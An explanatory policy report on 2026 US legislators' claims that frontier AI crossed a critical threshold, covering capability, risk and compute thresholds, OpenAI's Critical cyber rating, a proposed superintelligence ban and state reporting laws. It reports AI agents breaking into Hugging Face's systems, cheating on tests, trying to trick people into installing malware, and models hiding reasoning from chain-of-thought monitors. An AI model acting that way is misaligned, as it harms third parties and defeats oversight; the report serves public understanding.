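# Legislators' claims that frontier AI has crossed a critical risk threshold

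## What legislators said and what kinds of threshold exist

In 2026 a growing number of American legislators argued that the most advanced AI systems had become too dangerous to leave to the companies that build them. A few said AI had already crossed a threshold. In August Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the heads of three AI companies that AI had reached "a critical threshold". In September three state legislators cited an announcement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that its new model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own safety policy. Most of the others warned of a future catastrophe and did not mention a threshold.

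The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and searching a program for security flaws. Many frontier models also work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps by themselves when given a goal and some tools. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. "Most capable" is too imprecise for a legal definition, so laws often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

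### Capability, risk and compute

People on all sides of this argument use the word "threshold", and they mean at least three different things by it.

A capability threshold is the level of ability a model would need before it could cause severe harm. A company or government writes a description of that level, tests models against it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Safeguards are measures that make an ability less likely to lead to harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, restricting who may use it, isolating it from the internet and monitoring what it does.

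The Critical level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is a threshold of this kind. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, gives two conditions for it in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. One is that the model can find zero-days and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it, and an exploit is a working method of attack through a flaw. The other condition is that the model can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Neither condition includes how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt.

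A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept after counting the safeguards. Tests can inform that limit, but somebody has to choose it. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule, whatever its measured abilities. A developer can calculate the amount without testing the model for danger, which makes the threshold convenient for a statute but a poor guide to what the model can do.

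Cars have equivalents of all three. A car's top speed is a capability, which an engineer can measure on a closed track without anyone getting hurt. The number of road deaths a country tolerates is a risk threshold. Whether the country crosses it depends on brakes, speed limits and drivers as much as on engines, so track tests can't settle the question. The engine size above which a driver needs a different licence works like a compute threshold, since anyone can check it in the paperwork but it is only loosely related to danger. A crash is a demonstrated harm, a separate category for events that have happened and that somebody can trace to a cause.

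The comparison fails in one respect, because a car does not leave the track by itself. OpenAI says Astra's abilities could lead to severe harm in two ways. Malicious people might use the model to attack others, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. The company notes that the second danger also exists inside its own laboratories, before any customer has used the model. A developer can therefore create a risk merely by having a capable model and testing it. Being able to cause harm is still different from posing a risk of it, but the difference is smaller for these models than for cars.

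OpenAI's announcement of 1 September contains both kinds of judgement. The company wrote that Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" and that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI thus placed Astra above its capability threshold but within the risk it was willing to accept. Press reports immediately blurred the two judgements. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. A reader would think OpenAI had declared the model too risky, when it had just declared it fit to release.

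The companies' inconsistent terms have added to the confusion. The phrase "critical risk threshold" comes from Meta, which pledged in 2025 to stop development if a model reached that threshold and Meta could not mitigate the danger. Because mitigation comes after the threshold in that pledge, "risk" there means risk before safeguards, which is much closer to what OpenAI calls a capability.

### The statements, May to November 2026

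The sequence began in April, when Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote about it to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director at the White House (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). They worried mainly about the backlog of flaws, more than 99 percent of which were still unpatched when Anthropic made its announcement. They doubted that the existing arrangements for reporting and repairing flaws could handle so many.

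Most of the letter's seven requests are practical: a plan for sorting large numbers of vulnerability reports, early access to the models for vetted defenders, and help with patching for operators of critical infrastructure. The sixth is for federal agencies to "identify when models reach new thresholds" in cyber exploitation, in help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in AI research itself. For cyber, agencies would measure which kinds of flaw a model can reliably find or exploit, what each useful find costs, and how well the guardrails against misuse work. Officials would then use the results to judge whether a given release was more likely to reduce cybersecurity risk or to strengthen attackers. The letter thus proposes a capability test followed by a judgement of risk, but its signers did not claim that Mythos or any other model had crossed a threshold.

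Over the summer the discussion shifted from models' capabilities to incidents involving them. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that models of theirs had also got out of control. On 7 August OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. It had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below. OpenAI added that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

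Three days later, on 10 August, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development. House Democrats also wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for hearings. In the letter, which the Office of Representative Casar published, they wrote that the incidents were serious in themselves and "may be the canary in the coal mine". The same month, a group of senators asked the administration to explain "the public process and standards" by which it decides that a frontier model poses enough of a national security risk to justify restrictions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

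By 1 September OpenAI had changed Astra's designation from "cannot rule out" to "meets", because in further tests the model had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026), which repeats the designation.

Also on 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California who had sponsored state laws on frontier AI issued a joint statement. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) pointed to reports of agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They wrote that these behaviours "should serve as a warning shot to us all" and called on the laboratories to agree among themselves on a slower pace. They did not name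 a threshold, a company or a model.

The following week, several current and former Anthropic employees said publicly that AI could kill everyone, possibly within years. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, who then called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 11 September that Johnson had received a letter urging him to cancel the House's recess. Not everyone was alarmed. An anonymous senior Democrat said of the former employee whose post had set off the alarm, "I think he's wrong," and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

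Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the House leadership on 16 September. They asked for a response to the recent incidents, which they called "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", and for quick progress on pending bipartisan bills. The passages in the press release, Office of Representative Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), do not mention Astra or a threshold. Five of the ten, including Lori Trahan, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte, had also signed the May letter, when they wanted the government to learn to recognise dangerous abilities. By September they were reacting to intrusions that had taken place.

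Similar warnings drew wider backing in November. In a 17 November letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds told the Director of National Intelligence that AI was making software flaws easier to find and exploit and that "our defenses are not keeping pace". As evidence, they cited events such as AI's discovery of decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs on millions of websites, and the appearance of unauthorised AI agents in bank customers' accounts. Two days later, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. Their announcement lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the potential consequences of faster progress (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

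On 24 November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. The next day, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the reactions of three Democratic senators and of Sanders, an independent. Mark Kelly of Arizona called for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now". Brian Schatz of Hawaii found it indefensible to wait another year when "the risks are imminent and the alarm is nearly universal". The phrase "flashing red lights" came from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Sanders wanted Congress to immediately pause advanced AI development because the people creating AI "fear it could soon escape their own control". None of the four mentioned a threshold. The evidence had changed again, with Kelly and Sanders relying on the testimony of insiders.

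### Who claimed a crossing

Only Sanders made the claim outright. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold" (capitals in the original). Before that sentence, he cited promises from three companies. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta had made the pledge about a "critical risk threshold" that it could not mitigate. OpenAI, as Sanders quoted it, had promised to "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

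Each of these promises requires the company to stop only if its models are highly capable and its safety measures are missing or inadequate. Sanders's sentence about capabilities therefore addresses only the first condition. For the second, he relied on the July incidents, which he took as proof that the companies had lost control of their models, and on a recent report that AI had helped to create new viruses. He also quoted the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to nuclear weapons. He did not mention Astra or any test result.

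Sanders's claim also went beyond what OpenAI had concluded at the time. As of 10 August, the company had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for one model in one field, cybersecurity. Sanders wrote about "AI capabilities" in general and addressed three companies. Given his choice of words, he may well have had OpenAI's notice of 7 August in mind, but he did not cite it. Three weeks later, OpenAI reached a conclusion that supported part of his claim, but only for Astra's cyber abilities and on OpenAI's own definition.

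Reporting also changed his claim. Sanders's sentence about a threshold was about capabilities, but TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026) has him arguing that the technology "has become too risky to safely control". That is a fair summary of the letter's tone, and Sanders did write of "machines that humans cannot control".

Representative Greg Casar of Texas came close to saying that AI had crossed a threshold, though he didn't use the word "crossed". When he and Senator Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development, Casar spoke of "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" (Office of Senator Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). He presented this as already true. His threshold is about controllability, though, and a model could in principle cross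 it with quite modest hacking skills.

State senator Scott Wiener of California, Assemblymember Alex Bores of New York and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois, three of the five signers of the joint statement, publicised it with a press release from Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. In it, they described Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach "the company's 'critical' cybersecurity capability threshold". This wording carefully attributes the threshold to OpenAI and keeps the word "capability", leaving open whether the three legislators would have set the threshold at the same level. However, the sentence comes directly after one about the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that Astra was responsible, though OpenAI says it was not.

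The remaining statements are warnings. Calling an event a warning shot means that the serious harm has not happened yet and that the event is a sign of it. A person can believe that without having a view on which capability level a model has reached or a settled limit on acceptable risk, and none of these legislators proposed such a limit. Schatz's "imminent" is the nearest any of them came to stating a likelihood. People who report that legislators think AI has crossed a critical *risk* threshold are therefore attributing to them a judgement that none of them spelled out. The legislators could point to a company's finding about capability, a handful of real intrusions and the fears of people who work on the models.

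Whether that is enough to justify a pause, or an audit, or nothing new at all, depends on four questions.

- What does OpenAI's rating show? The company wrote the definition, assessed the model and announced the result. Anyone who cites the crossing is relying on that work.
- Is a dangerous capability sufficient grounds to act before it has hurt anyone? Under OpenAI's policy, a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards, after which the company may release the model. Sanders treats the same level as a reason to stop.
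- Does present evidence support the fear of losing control? By loss of control people usually mean that a system acts outside the authority of its developer or user and that nobody can readily stop or correct it. They differ on how severe and how lasting it has to be, and the phrase now covers everything from a test agent that got onto the internet to the end of human government.
- Who sets the threshold, and who judges that a model has crossed it? The 35 House members wanted federal agencies to do the detecting, and Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies. When Astra came out, OpenAI had set the level, found that its own model met it, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

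## The case that development must slow or stop

Sanders, Casar and the five state legislators behind the joint statement all want AI development to slow down, and Sanders and Casar want part of it to stop for good. If OpenAI withdrew Astra's Critical rating tomorrow, most of their argument would still stand, because it depends less on any test result than on how little developers can say about the systems they build. In outline it goes like this:

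1. Developers say that they do not fully understand or control their systems.
2. Capabilities grow faster than safety work does, and faster than legislatures can pass laws.
3. Nobody could undo some of the possible failures.
4. Limits must therefore come before there is proof of a catastrophe.

### From what developers admit to a case for limits

The companies supply most of the evidence on understanding and control. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, producing a system too complex for anyone to describe in full. Researchers can identify individual mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. Pachocki calls the largest training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and says the results get harder to interpret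 as models become more capable.

OpenAI's main check on a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works towards an answer. The company tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this check less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it out.

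Sanders goes further than Pachocki. In his office's September press release, he says company leaders publicly acknowledge that the technology "is escaping their control". Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's agents overstepped their limits in July, but he considers Astra significantly better aligned than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (Alignment is the work of getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He does concede that OpenAI is losing some of its ability to tell whether a model would misbehave. That may be reason enough to slow development, even if the technology is not escaping control.

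The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* presents Pachocki's essay alongside figures that OpenAI published the same day, 6 September. Before June, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its human staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But running time does not measure progress. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

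Pachocki strongly expects that this pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He is not confident that alignment will keep up. Altman apparently is not either. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". Casar says cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

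Progress in capability can be measured, at least roughly, but nobody has a unit for progress in safety. The premise that safety is falling behind therefore rests on the judgement of people such as Pachocki and Altman, who are well placed to know but cannot measure the gap.

Sanders fears failures of very different sizes. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports his worry about a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Societies have recovered from both, though after terrible harm. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders described a super-intelligent AI that "could replace humans in controlling the planet". Nobody, including a later Congress, could undo that. A permanent ban needs this larger fear to justify it, while the risk of a disaster like Chernobyl would be enough to justify a pause.

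Anyone who accepts that an irreversible failure is possible has little reason to wait for proof, because the proof might be the failure itself. Sanders compares the situation to speeding toward a cliff, where he says easing off the accelerator isn't enough: "You hit the brakes." Casar objects to letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

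The same premises could support a permanent ban, a temporary pause or a negotiated slowdown, and people who accept them disagree about which they want.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban would cover developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would count a system as superintelligence if it met either of two tests, one about human performance and the other about the power to disempower humanity. The sponsors published the bill itself three weeks later, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported a definition that differs from the summary's.

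| Test | Summary of 3 September | Bill text of 23 September, as Stan reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Beats people in most domains or tasks |
| Disempowerment | Could plan and bring about humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

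The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems whose training took at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This is an odd condition for ending the pause, because a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

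Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

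People who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the September summary, companies could also face "the corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means forced dissolution.

Under the bill, the department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would begin without waiting for one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to pausing without other countries. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now", as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The example supports the idea that rivals can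 agree, but it gives less support to pausing first, because Reagan did not stop building weapons before he negotiated.

Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence bill on 3 September and published its text on 23 September, when it still had no number, but news reports differ on whether they had formally introduced it. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk wrongly reported that they had done so on 3 September. That day's press release referred to "forthcoming legislation", and Forkast noted that the proposal had no bill number, committee referral or list of cosponsors. Stan wrote that the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, while Roll Call wrote that day that they had "unveiled" it and called it "as-yet unnumbered". By contrast, an earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data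 Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has a number, S. 4214, and an official print marked as introduced.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but it has supporters inside AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Even so, he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which stops short of endorsing a permanent one.

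The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also backed a ban that could be lifted. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes their call for it to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar, by contrast, call their own ban permanent.

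### Would the ban cover Astra?

OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. People generally use "AGI" for a system that equals human reasoning and "superintelligence" for one that surpasses it. The summary of 3 September removes this distinction by counting a system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks as superintelligence.

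If Brockman was right, Astra probably met the summary's definition on its first day. It may have done so even if he was exaggerating, because a "broad range" of tasks need not be a majority, and the summary also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to reach the required level.

A pause on development would delay OpenAI's next model. The ban also covers deployment, so OpenAI would have to withdraw a model that customers were already using, and the department would supervise its destruction. Casar may have intended something like this. He regards today's models as beyond proper control, and he said in the press release that Congress should immediately ban systems "too powerful to control".

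The bill's wording, as Stan reports it, is harder to meet because a system has to beat people in most domains or tasks. Whether Astra does depends on which people and which tasks. It would probably outperform an average adult at many kinds of mental work, from translation to programming, but at fewer if the comparison were with the best specialist in each field. Someone also has to list the tasks before anyone can judge whether a system beats people at "most" of them. Pachocki doubts that such comparisons are the right ones. He writes that an AI system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses "enough of them".

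A bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already defined superintelligence more narrowly. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill describes a system that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. A model as capable as Brockman suggests would fall outside this definition if it could not modify itself in that way.

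The disempowerment test is even harder to apply, because evaluators cannot directly test whether a model could overthrow a government. They can test for parts of that ability, such as hacking, deceiving people or resisting shutdown, but they have no accepted method for combining the results. Arms control, which Sanders often cites, avoids this problem by measuring physical things. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and they can weigh it without first deciding whether a government is able to destroy a city.

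The bill moves partway towards countable criteria by naming "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call writes that the bill bans systems with any of these characteristics, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If Roll Call is right, the ban would reach well beyond superintelligence, since the state legislators were already complaining in September about AI agents that tried to trick people.

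Supporters of the bill reply that the department, as regulator, would write the missing tests with advice from its expert board, so Congress would not have to settle the science in a statute. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a public petition, relays a version of this reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. In drug law, for example, legislators require medicines to be safe, and specialists work out what that means for each one.

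This is a good answer for the pause, which depends on a number that a developer can calculate, so nothing urgent depends on the vaguer definitions while the department starts its work. It is a less complete answer for the ban. A developer who faces 20 years in prison needs to know before training a system whether it will be illegal, and according to Pachocki, even the people who run the training cannot always predict what it will produce. Requiring plans in advance would help, because the department could refuse permission before anyone built anything, but the department would also have to predict the result of the training.

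### Slowing down by agreement

A larger group wants development to slow without a ban. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among them. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence Inc. (formerly of OpenAI), and Pachocki.

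The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In Sanders's terms, they wanted brakes fitted but did not ask anyone to press them yet. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company in equally conditional terms, saying that the need to slow AI's advance may arise "at some point in the future" (quoted in the newsletter thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

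The signers turned to government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that does so by itself falls behind.

Five weeks later the state legislators asked the companies to solve this problem among themselves immediately. They proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, or MAP Framework, which all frontier AI laboratories would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify independently. Bores and colleagues thought such coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe. The word "pacing" is gentler than the headline of the New York press release, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026).

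The five legislators who asked companies for a pact had already passed laws. They wrote that the framework was not "a replacement for robust actions" by states, the federal government or international bodies. They started with the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than government could currently act, and because the laboratories already had the technical expertise. They also thought the laboratories had a moral duty to deal with dangers they had set in motion.

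The one-page statement leaves the difficult parts to the negotiators. The legislators do not say who the third parties would be or what they would inspect. The slowdown is supposed to last until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but nobody has a unit for measuring progress in safety.

An inspector who checked only whether a company had paused its most dangerous model could report a slowdown even if the company's total use of computing power had barely changed. The Next Web reports OpenAI figures that illustrate this. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI had restricted Astra for security and had not promised to slow down overall.

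Three days after the legislators' statement, Pachocki came close to endorsing what they had asked for. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which he would like auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce.

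Pachocki does not want development to stop, however. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence, since people will need capable and well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. He believes there is now "a narrow window" for using the best models to protect critical systems. A long pause under the Sanders and Casar bill could use up that window, at least if developers elsewhere carried on. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The July signers described the same competitive pressure, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants it to ease.

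### The campaign in Britain

UK legislators were asking for binding rules before any of this happened. The nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for legislation on the most powerful AI systems, and Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that the number of lawmakers supporting the campaign had passed 100 that December. They came from several parties and sat in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

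The campaign statement warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, goes further. He wants countries to prohibit superintelligence and restrict the technologies that lead to it, but not to restrict specialised AI for science and medicine. A parliamentarian who backs binding rules does not necessarily support a prohibition. The 100 also did not say that any model had crossed a threshold, and in December 2025 they could not have been referring to Mythos, Astra or the July intrusions. A spokesperson for the government's technology department replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK" under existing rules.

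## The case for reporting and audits, and how laws define the danger

Many legislators would start by making AI developers disclose the risks they find, report serious incidents to a government office and let outsiders check their safety work. These duties would bind developers without stopping them from building anything. People can support them without deciding whether Astra or any other model has crossed a threshold, and the supporters disagree about much else. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier AI, later signed the call for an industry-wide slowdown.

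### What governments don't know

To set a limit on AI risk, legislators would need to know what the newest models can do, how often they overstep their limits and how well the safeguards hold, and governments mostly lack this information. Developers know some of it about their own models, and everyone else learns what the developers choose to publish. Nearly four weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, but California requires a public report on a new model only at release. President Trump has signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but ArcaMax describes those reviews as voluntary.

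In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, California's legislators gave as one reason for the law that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. They also wanted the state to hear about incidents promptly, so that it could respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, makes a similar argument for a Senate bill on testing. MIRI favors disclosure before deployment because it gives government "much-needed situational awareness".

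Public health offers a precedent. Doctors in many countries must report every case of measles, even mild ones, because officials need to know about single cases to tell whether an outbreak has begun. The system depends on a definition of measles that every doctor can apply.

AI has few definitions of that quality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one governance proposal, objects that loss of control, recursive self-improvement and even cyber capability "lack agreed evaluation methods". The proposal would have left a federal centre to develop the methods later with the companies it was going to measure. The critique also cites the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials still had no settled definition of an incident that a company must report.

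Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by defining danger through things that are easier to measure, such as computing power, revenue, deaths and dollars of damage.

### Three state laws with one set of definitions

SB 53, the first of the three state laws, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases one and tell the state about certain incidents.

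Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

"Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

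- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is half of a risk threshold, because the legislators put numbers on how bad the incident would have to be but not on how likely. They also did not limit how much risk a developer may create or set a capability threshold. Instead, each large developer has to set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how it tests for them. OpenAI's Critical level is the kind of threshold California expects a company to write.

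The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a full copy can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
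- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Of California's triggers for reporting a critical safety incident, only the one for deception requires no harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state as a critical safety incident unless someone was injured or killed.

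The legislators narrowed the reporting triggers to answer the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made for that purpose in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The changes included limiting some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, dropping the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

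Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators on amendments to bring it into line with California's law, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), use California's numbers for computing power, revenue, deaths and damage, and the same four incident triggers.

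New York gives developers much less time. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules. BillTrack50 lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As of December 2026, the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

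Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses California's definitions and triggers, with New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, and the audits begin a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

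From then on, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have or hire people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

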